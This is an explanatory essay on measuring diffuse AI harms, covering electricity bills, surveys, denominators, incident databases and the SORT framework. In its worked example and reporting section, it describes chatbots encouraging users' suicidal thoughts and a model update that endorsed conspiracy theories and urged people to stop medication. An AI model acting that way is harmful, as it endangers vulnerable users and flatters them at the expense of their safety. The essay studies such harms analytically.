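# Local Experience and Aggregate Statistics in Measuring Diffuse AI Harms

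## What diffuse AI harms are and why personal experience and national figures disagree

A diffuse harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is spread over many people, often small for each and uneven across them, with no single event that marks it. It therefore lacks the kind of record left when a driverless car hits a cyclist or a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose. Those events have a date, a place, a victim and usually a machine log, so investigators can reconstruct what happened and others can count the incident.

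Electricity is the clearest example. AI models run in data centres, whose power use can raise bills for households that had no part in the decision to build them. Similarly, a firm that gives its junior work to a model may dismiss nobody but stop advertising junior jobs, so a graduate might have to send eighty applications where thirty used to be enough. Information can also get worse without anyone publishing a notable lie. When passable machine-written pages fill the search results, readers take a little longer to find a page they can trust, or they stop looking.

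*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why safety work tends to miss diffuse harms. No single moment stands out. Cause is hard to establish because people often have existing problems. Someone who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may use it because they are isolated. Measurement is also difficult, since the researcher has to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline before starting. The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but after many of them the user may find it harder to consider any other view. This is a position paper that reasons from research on social media, so it explains how such a harm could build up but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

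When AI harms are diffuse, a family or town that is certain it has lost out and an economist who finds no loss in the national figure can both be right, though each often concludes that the other is confused. Simple arithmetic can explain how.

### A million electricity bills

Take a state with a million households (the numbers are invented). A utility builds new lines and a substation for a data centre and recovers the money from the 20,000 households in its territory, 2 per cent of the total, who each pay $30 a month more. The data centre also pays towards the wider grid, which saves the other 980,000 households $1 a month each. The extra payments come to $600,000 and the savings to $980,000, so the average bill changes by

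($600,000 − $980,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = −$0.38

The average bill falls by 38 cents a month, but 20,000 households are $360 a year worse off. The median doesn't show their losses either, because the median household saves a dollar a month. The average would rise only if more than one household in 31 paid the extra $30 a month.

Exposure means contact with the thing that might cause the harm. Here, the exposed households are the 20,000 in the utility's territory. A rate is the number of harms divided by the number of people at risk. The count is of little use alone, since 500 angry letters amount to one for every 40 households in a territory of 20,000 but one for every 2,000 in a territory of a million. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, such as the cost here to households that signed nothing.

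The $30 and the $1 are differences from the counterfactual, not from last year's bill. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the data centre. Suppose higher fuel prices would have added $10 to every bill anyway. Then bills rise by $40 for the 20,000 and by $9 for everyone else. All million households correctly report higher bills, but if they all blame the data centre, 980,000 of them are wrong, because without it they would be paying a dollar more.

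### Where the disagreement comes from

As in the toy example, averages in real data can hide uneven changes. The US Federal Reserve surveys households about their finances each year. *Overall Financial Well-Being*, the chapter covering October 2025, reports that 73 per cent of adults were "doing okay" or "living comfortably", the same as a year earlier. But the share fell 4 percentage points among families with incomes below $25,000 and 5 points among Black adults, while it rose 3 points among people aged 45 to 59.

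A figure can also cover the wrong area or group. If the 20,000 exposed households all live in one town of 25,000 households, the answer depends entirely on where the analyst draws the line:

| Area | Households | Share exposed | Average change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 25,000 | 80% | +$23.80 |
| County | 100,000 | 20% | +$5.20 |
| State | 1,000,000 | 2% | −$0.38 |

The same contrast appears in forecasts. Bove (2026), in *Americans' AI hate wave might just be gathering steam*, reports a modelling study in which wholesale electricity costs rise by 6 to 29 per cent nationally by 2030 and by as much as 57 per cent in Virginia. But measuring a smaller area is not always better, because power grids cross state lines. New Jersey's grid spans thirteen states, so an analyst who looks only at the area around a data centre can miss distant households that pay for it.

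Personal experience and national figures sometimes measure different things. *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) cites official data showing that US residential electricity prices rose 27 per cent from 2021 to 2025, or about 6 per cent a year. Someone who remembers paying $120 in 2021 and now pays $152 is thinking about the whole increase, while an annual inflation figure covers only the most recent year. Bills also differ from prices, because a bill is price multiplied by use, and a cold winter raises it even if the price stays the same. Similarly, the official unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

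A household also usually can't see why its energy costs rose. Its bill shows a total and a few charges, none of them for a distant data centre. Kennedy and Kikuchi's survey for the Pew Research Center asked people whose energy costs had gone up about six possible reasons. For data centres, 43 per cent chose "major reason" and 26 per cent chose "not sure", the highest "not sure" share of the six. The reason most often called major, at 64 per cent, was utility companies wanting more money. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier Pew survey of 8,512 adults, in which 67 per cent of those who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, against 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. Informed people may know better, people with painful bills may read more about the subject, or the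 coverage itself may persuade people. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Living near a data centre is also a poor guide to who is harmed by one. Axios, in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), reported polling by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs. According to KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, only 8 per cent of the opponents in that poll knew of a data centre near their home. It is mostly fair to conclude that the other 92 per cent have no grievance over noise or lost farmland, but they may have one over electricity bills, because the cost is spread across the grid and people can pay it without ever seeing the building.

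Finally, a sample can be too small to detect the harm. A survey of 1,000 households in the toy state would contain about 20 exposed ones. If bills vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of $40, the standard error of the average change is $40 ÷ √1,000, or about $1.26, which is too large to detect a true change of 38 cents. Detecting it with any confidence would take more than 40,000 households. But an analyst who knows which 20 households are exposed can look at them alone. Their standard error is $40 ÷ √20, or about $9, which is small enough to detect a $30 rise.

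Subgroup analysis works only if the analyst picks the group beforehand, for a reason. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup and that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. An analyst who tests twenty arbitrary groups at the usual 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm on average, even if no group was harmed. The Federal Reserve doesn't publish separate estimates for its smaller racial and ethnic groups because the samples are too small, so a real loss in one of those groups would not appear in its tables.

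### What each kind of evidence is good for

Personal experience is the best source on how strongly a harm affects people. In a November 2025 survey by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, 68 per cent of adults said that energy costs strained their finances to some degree, and 23 per cent said they strained them a lot. Price indices do not measure this strain, so surveys have to ask people about it. The people affected often know at least part of the mechanism, as when a customer spots a new charge on a bill or a recruiter tells a job applicant that a model now writes the first drafts. They also know about losses that no agency records, such as evenings spent on applications or a growing distrust of what they read.

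People affected by a diffuse AI harm can't tell from their own experience how many others are in the same position, or what their own bill would have been otherwise. Those questions call for statistics, which can show how common the harm is, how exposed people compare with unexposed people, and how the harm changes over time.

Some projects try to collect both personal observations and national figures. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, repeated every two months in many countries, that sets people's own observations beside figures like the unemployment rate. One question is whether respondents know anyone who has lost a job to automation. The question is sensible, but the answers do not give a rate of job loss. If one worker in a thousand loses a job this way and each respondent knows 300 workers at random, about a quarter of respondents will truthfully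 answer yes. A rise in that fraction would be worth watching, but treating the fraction itself as the share of jobs lost would overstate the losses by a factor of more than 200.

### Self, town and country

People also give different verdicts depending on how far from home the question points. The Federal Reserve has asked Americans about their own finances, their local economy and the national economy since 2017, and its tables for the survey include these years:

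| Year | Own finances okay or comfortable | Local economy good or excellent | National economy good or excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 2022 | 73% | 38% | 18% |
| 2025 | 73% | 45% | 26% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, since "doing okay" is an easier standard to meet than "good", so the changes over time are more informative. From 2019 to 2025, the share of people who said they were doing okay financially fell by 2 points, while the share who rated the local economy as good fell by 18 and the share who rated the national economy as good fell by 24. A similar pattern appears outside the United States and on questions that aren't specifically about money. In *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, Ritchie cites a 30-country Ipsos survey in which people more often called 2025 a bad year for their country than for themselves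 and their family.

Opinions of AI follow the same pattern, with people rating its effect on their own lives more favourably than its wider effects. In a September 2026 survey of 1,004 New Jersey adults, 30 per cent saw a positive effect of AI on their own daily life and 21 per cent a negative one (Rutgers-Eagleton Poll, 2026, *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits*). For jobs, 14 per cent saw a positive effect and 43 per cent a negative one, and for the environment the figures were 12 and 48 per cent.

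With data centres the pattern is reversed, and people are more negative the closer the question comes to home. The same poll found 62 per cent opposed to one somewhere in the state, 64 per cent to one in a neighbouring county and 72 per cent to one in their own town. In a Stockton University poll described in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. These results don't really contradict the economic surveys, because people describing the economy are reporting conditions, while people asked about a local data centre are deciding whether to accept noise and land use when most of the benefit goes elsewhere. Opposition to a local data centre is therefore weak evidence that an existing one has harmed anybody.

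Opposition to local data centres does not closely track opinion about AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic than non-users about its effect on the country, but almost exactly as opposed to a data centre nearby.

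Question wording can strongly affect survey results. The Milltown poll found more people willing to accept a data centre near their home (38 per cent) than against it (34 per cent), far from the Annenberg result. Lundry describes an experiment by the pollster TrueDot, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. Half the sample was asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent chose "a lot" or "some". The other half could first answer that there had been no influence, and the share fell to 33 per cent. Surveys that ask people how much something has harmed them can be inflated in the same way, and a first question that lets people answer "not at all" is a simple way to guard against this.

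People experience their household and some of their town directly but depend on the news for the rest of the country, which may be why the nation looks worse to them than their own lives. Brookings, in *Is the economic news becoming more negative* (2024), found that US economic coverage had grown more negative than economic conditions warranted, especially since 2021, and cited research linking the tone of news to consumer sentiment. A Norges Bank staff blog post, *Do economic news outlets prefer bad news?*, disputes that the news has a standing negative bias. It examined nearly 40 years of monthly coverage in major US newspapers and found that the apparent negativity disappears after accounting for the fact that unemployment rises fast and falls slowly, and that journalists write about what is coming. Good Authority, in *The puzzle of Americans' economic pessimism isn't a puzzle at all*,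 describes an earlier study of coverage from 1980 to 2011 that also found it followed leading indicators more closely than present conditions.

The two sides do not directly contradict each other, since Brookings describes a recent drift and the Norges Bank researchers describe a long-run average. On either account, a person's view of the country partly reflects a forecast, so it can be gloomy while the current statistics are fine.

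Prices reach people more directly, but people do not weigh them as a statistician would. In *Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations* (2021), Francesco D'Acunto, Ulrike Malmendier and colleagues matched US shoppers' purchases to their beliefs about inflation. The shoppers relied on the prices of things they bought often, regardless of their share of the budget, and gave increases more weight than cuts of the same size. The Federal Reserve's survey contains a regional hint of the same effect. Outside metropolitan areas, the share of people hurt by higher prices had dropped sharply, and ratings of the local economy rose 6 points in 2025. Inside metropolitan areas, that share had barely moved, and ratings fell 3 points. Electricity bills come every month, so in the toy state 20,000 households would notice theirs at once, while very few of the other 980,000 would ever mention the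 dollar.

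## Stating the question: who is at risk, of what, and over what period

Before anyone can count the harmed households in the toy state, someone has to write down what "harmed" means. Epidemiologists call this written rule a case definition, and they use it to decide which patients belong in the count of an outbreak. They also need a denominator, the number of people, uses or hours at risk, to turn the count into a rate. If fuel prices rise in the same year, so that every bill goes up by at least $9 a month, the answer depends on the definition and the denominator:

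| What counts as a case | Denominator | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill at least $5 a month higher than last year | All households in the state | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Bill at least $5 a month higher than without the data centre | All households in the state | 20,000 | 2% |
| Bill at least $5 a month higher than without the data centre | Households in the utility's territory | 20,000 | 100% |

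An analyst could report that the harm is universal or that it is rare without making an arithmetic error. The first row ignores the counterfactual, so the choice is between the other two, and it depends on who is asking. A governor needs the 2 per cent figure, while the utility's regulator needs the 100 per cent figure.

Trends in real data can also reverse depending on which firms are counted. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines yearly figures from the telecoms company Verizon on data breaches at financial firms. Between the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025, breaches fell from 117 to 50 among firms with 1,000 or more employees but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. Anyone who had seen only the large-firm figures would have reported an improvement. The fall among large firms is probably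 noise, because about 70 per cent of the breaches have no firm size attached and the organisations that send Verizon their data change from year to year.

Choosing a denominator causes as much trouble. Santoro's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) gives three options for AI in hospitals: every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of them invisible to staff. Suppose two hospitals each make 20,000 AI-assisted decisions a year. Hospital A has 1.2 million outputs and 12 recorded injuries, and hospital B has 400,000 outputs and 8 recorded injuries. A has 10 injuries per million outputs and B has 20, so A looks twice as safe. But A has 0.6 injuries per thousand decisions, compared with 0.4 at B. Decisions are the better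 denominator for patients, since a vendor could lower its injury rate per output just by having the software produce more outputs that nobody reads.

People often quote counts of AI incidents without a denominator. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 as evidence that documented harm is accelerating and that deployment is outrunning safety work. But *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how often AI does harm per use, how much people use it, and how readily people notice and report the harm. The count rose by 55 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If use of AI doubled over the same year, recorded incidents per use fell by more than a fifth.

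### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts settle these choices in advance by filling in a template: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [time]?" They call it SORT, after its four parts. The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them, the risk event is the harm to be counted, and the time is the period of observation. For the toy state, the question might be: among households in the utility's territory that share the cost of the new lines, how many pay at least $5 a month more than they would have without the data centre, per calendar year?

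As the example shows, SORT is awkward for diffuse harms because the risk event has to be countable, so a continuous loss needs a threshold. With a threshold of $5 a month, a household that loses $5 counts the same as one that loses $30, and with a threshold of $50, nobody in the toy state counts as harmed. Mengesha and colleagues modelled SORT on PICO, a template for clinical questions that includes a comparison group, but SORT does not include one and compares one period with the next instead. It can therefore show that a harm is becoming more frequent, but not that AI caused it, unless the analyst includes the counterfactual in the risk event, as the $5 rule does.

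The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods and grades the evidence for each estimate. Mengesha and colleagues set out four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** read the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
- **Tier 2:** combine several partial sources into one estimate.
- **Tier 3:** ask experts for a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** abstain, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

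The whole answer gets the same grade as its weakest estimate. Abstaining counts as a finding because a regulator can learn from it which data are missing.

Dividing harm by exposure in each period gives a rate, and the change in that rate, taken together with the change in exposure, places the harm on one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
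| Escalating | Up | Up or flat | Urgent: more monitoring, a search for causes, perhaps regulation |
| Mitigating | Down or flat | Up | Keep watching in case a safeguard fails |
| Concentrating | Up or flat | Down | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Down | Down or flat | Continue what seems to work |

If the evidence can't establish whether a harm is growing or receding, the harm is unclassifiable. The labels don't describe how large a harm is, so a receding harm can still be a heavy burden.

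Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If one fraud victim in 20 complains to the authorities in both years, complaints grow at the same rate as fraud. But if the share who complain rises from one in 20 to one in 15, complaints go up by a third even if fraud doesn't increase.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In the main worked example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them. The period is a calendar year, and the example compares 2024 with 2025. A case is defined by what the chatbot did, so it may involve no injury.

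No public source counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a tier 2 estimate. The key number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15 per cent. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the US, they estimated that American weekly users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. An average of about 51 million in 2024 gives

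51 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

and an average of about 154 million in 2025 gives 12 million. They then assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave a bad response 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
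| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.56 |

The paper gives the last ratio as 3/1.7, which is upside down and equals about 1.76. It should be 1.67/3, or 0.56. Harm per conversation fell by 44 per cent while total harm rose by 67 per cent, and the verdict is "mitigating".

Someone judging whether the safeguards work needs the rate, and someone staffing a crisis line needs the total. The 0.15 per cent sounds tiny, but for a product with 700 or 800 million weekly users it is over a million people, which is how Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) expressed it.

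The incident databases record only a handful of people, compared with these millions. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports that contributors send in, had two matching cases in 2024, both suicides. For 2025 it had twelve entries, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general stories. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories. When their software tallied the harm in the AI Incident Database's entries, it got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the general stories accounted for almost all of the increase, and one of them was OpenAI's own statement about its users.

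The databases mostly contain cases that ended in injury, death or a lawsuit, and nobody can report a case until someone discovers the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Her family's knowledge of what happened is far more certain than any estimate in the millions, but one case can't establish a rate. Dividing the handful of known cases by 4 million wouldn't give the risk of death from a bad response either, because nobody knows how many deaths went unrecorded or how many would have happened anyway.

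### How far to trust the estimate

The failure shares are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The ratio between them could still be right if the tests overstate failure by the same factor in both years.

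The ratio depends almost entirely on the assumed failure share. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful responses by multiplying conversations by that share, so the number of conversations cancels when they divide harmful responses by conversations. The 0.56 is just the fall in the assumed share, from 60 per cent to a weighted average of 33. They also ran a simulation that allowed each harm estimate to be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The results were 58.6 per cent "mitigating", 31.6 per cent "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent "escalating". Those margins imply a 95 per cent range for the ratio of roughly 0.18 to 1.7, which includes a substantial worsening. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though harm was calculated from exposure, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

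Other tests of the same models show smaller improvements. Clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI found 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the October 2025 model than from the older GPT-4o, compared with the 87 per cent reduction implied by a drop from 60 to 8 per cent. Applying the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onwards raises the ratio from 0.56 to about 0.7. The results also depend on how a case is defined. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scored models on whether they produced content that broke the company's rules, and between August and October failures fell from 13 to 7 per cent on one self-harm test and from 20 to 11 per cent on another. On the test of whether responses fully met the company's standards, failures fell from 23 to 9 per cent. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All these measures point towards improvement, but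 its size is uncertain.

Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's data to the whole market, although OpenAI's share of use fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent over the two years and Google had published no equivalent figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. If ChatGPT improved as they assume but every rival's failure share stayed at 60 per cent, then with rivals at 40 per cent of use in 2025, the average failure share would be about 44 per cent and the ratio 0.73. The direction of the result is again unchanged, as long as people in distress use each product in proportion to its traffic.

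Pooling all ages is more worrying, because most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers. If teenagers had a tenth of the conversations and their failure share stayed at 60 per cent while everyone else's halved to 30, the pooled figure would be 33, the same as now, even though teenagers had seen no improvement. There is some reason to suspect a gap between teenagers and other users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests using more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Those tests covered several mental health conditions, so the result isn't comparable with the 8 per cent, but it is a good reason to ask a separate question about teenagers.

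A conversation is also a poor unit of exposure. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations, where they had sometimes failed. Hours of use might be a better denominator, but an average would hide heavy users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If 2 per cent did so every day, they would account for about a quarter of all teenage use, assuming an average of 15 minutes a day.

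The choice of period can also reverse the answer. A month-by-month calculation from the paper's own inputs gives more than 600,000 harmful responses in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December, after the model changed. The annual total rose, but by December the monthly total was roughly back to its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a spike that reverses within a period.

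### Why self-driving cars are easier

Self-driving cars already have a case definition. US regulators require companies to report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury, a tow-away or certain other damage. Companies reported 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The natural denominator is miles driven, because every mile is an opportunity to crash and vehicles record their mileage. Abraham and colleagues use the mileage that companies must report to California, while Mengesha and colleagues estimated national mileage at 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By those national estimates, the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles while the number of crashes nearly doubled.

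Even here the denominator is partly a guess. The 2025 figure is based on the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, scaled up using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49 and 68 per cent. Using either estimate alone gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles. That whole range is below 9.4, so the conclusion holds. No similar range is available for chatbots or hiring software. As Santoro points out, nearly every large US employer uses software to sort job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions it shapes.

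All of these crashes are gross harm. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm that AI prevented, which for cars means the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same roads. If humans would have had 6 reportable crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,122 in 2025, so the self-driving cars would have prevented about 100 crashes on net. The people injured in the 1,021 crashes would still be injured, and many of them would be different people from those who were spared. In the toy state, gross harm was $600,000 a month and net harm was minus $380,000. For chatbots, a net figure would have to include the people whom a good response helped, and nobody has estimated that number.

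### Questions the data can't answer

Deliberate harm is much harder to measure, because exposure doesn't build up through recorded use. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and failed ones usually go unreported. In Verizon's data, 87 and then 96 per cent of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed breaches, against 28 and 34 per cent across the sector. Large firms have to disclose breaches but probably deal with most failed attacks in private, so the total number of attacks is unknown and these percentages aren't attackers' success rates. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on AI-enabled attacks against these firms.

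Mengesha and colleagues also abstained on deepfake investment scams, where the choice of denominator could reverse the verdict. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If the denominator is the 249 million American adults who use the internet, a number that has hardly changed, the rate rose by half and the trajectory is "escalating". The better denominator is the number of scam attempts people receive. They suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but no one has a usable count. The numerator is weak too, since only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and older surveys suggest that fewer than one fraud victim in 20 complains to a consumer body or the government.

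Missing data can make the method fail even when nobody is attacking it. For wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error, the AI Incident Database gave 6 cases in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, while a list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union, a legal advocacy group, had two in each year. Police forces do not publish how often they run facial-recognition searches, so there was no reliable exposure figure to compare with either count. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring harms too private or too diffuse for anyone to report requires both surveys of how common they are and data from the companies that run the systems.

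## Collecting and reading reports from people affected

Suppose a customer of the toy state's utility sends the regulator two bills that differ by $40 a month and points to a new substation charge. If the bills are genuine, the letter proves that at least one household pays the charge and shows how the cost reached the bill. Five hundred such letters from different addresses prove that at least 500 households pay it. Reports can therefore establish that a harm exists, how it works and the minimum number of households affected, but not its rate or cause. Nobody knows how many affected customers didn't write, or what the bills would have been without the data centre.

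Reports are most valuable for harms that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. It noticed because the complaints went viral. A less striking problem, or one that developed more slowly, might never have attracted enough posts to be noticed.

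### How the incident databases collect reports

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. By about May 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, and human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. The project tells users to treat the contents as "public incidents" rather than as everything known to have happened. Many of the early entries came from the first three pages of Google results.

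The OECD's monitor is automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can look like a second incident. The overview gives the daily total of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

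These choices have a large effect on the totals. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both databases on the same day in August 2024 for harm to workers. The OECD monitor returned 600 US entries since the start of 2023, of which 35 per cent were marked as future threats. The AI Incident Database returned 57 from its whole collection, after Ledford removed speculative harms. Neither number is an estimate of how many workers AI has harmed, and the graduate who now sends eighty applications instead of thirty would probably not appear in either database.

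News sourcing favours dramatic events because a case must pass through six stages to enter a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If a dramatic event has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, 53 per cent of such events enter the database. If a diffuse harm has a 50 per cent chance at each stage, only 1.6 per cent do, so the dramatic event is 34 times as likely to be included. Their example of a harm that goes unrecorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't spoken. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

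*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child. The paper warns that dependency and long-term emotional harm rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Databases built on media coverage also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents.

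Some harms don't divide into incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and an editor could record one incident or one for every family. Paeth and colleagues add that editors often can't establish cause, because they can't observe what would have happened without the AI system.

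### Checking news reports against compulsory ones

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test how well news-based records track events, because California requires companies testing the cars to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025.

The news-based record was late and sparse. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, but the fitted delay curve implies a median of only about 17, so a few cases that surfaced years later account for most of the average. Delay makes the most recent months look quieter than they were, and the analysis has to correct for it. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means they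 were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. Shifting the news series by two months raised it only to 0.20.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. "Endemic" means persistently present.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody noticed any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
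| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, but fewer per use and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and minor incidents, with working controls |

The news series and the state series fell into the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months. Some agreement happens by luck. If one series spends half its months in a phase and the other spends a fifth, they will coincide there in about a tenth of months even if they are unrelated. Adding up these coincidences over all the phases gave 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most that was possible:

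(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so the news record said almost nothing about the phase of the official one. Much of the failure comes from silence. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California never had a month without a collision. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, or a third. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, so there is an error somewhere in the dates or the count.)

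The comparison is also a little unfair to the database, because its 75 incidents include Tesla cars under human supervision and a case involving the navigation app Waze, and they come from anywhere, while the official reports cover only California. But one discrepancy doesn't depend on this difference in scope. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state record fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none, while the news-based risk score rose slightly over the following six months because coverage had surged.

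Abraham and colleagues then tried reading the incidents as an expert would. They dropped the Tesla cases, concentrated on California and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked its expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They matched two of these to the period of highest risk in the state data. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they acted as their own experts and no independent panel repeated the exercise. They also assumed that companies don't make their cars less safe over time, so that incidents follow miles driven. They therefore recovered where and when companies deployed cars, but could not have detected cars becoming more dangerous.

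### Comparing complaints with other complaints

Drug-safety agencies often receive reports without knowing how many people take each drug. They get round this by comparing one drug's reports with the reports on all the others, a method known as disproportionality analysis. Suppose a complaints register for AI companion apps holds 200 reports on one app, of which 40 mention lost sleep. It holds 2,000 reports on all other apps, of which 100 mention lost sleep. The ratio is

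(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 2,000) = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 per cent range for this ratio runs from about 2.9 to 5.6. But the ratio is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the app's users are four times as likely to lose sleep, because its denominators are reports, not users. Suppose the app has 1 million users and the others have 2.5 million between them. Then both groups send 40 sleep complaints per million users, and the ratio is 4 only because the app's users send fewer complaints about everything else, 160 per million against 760.

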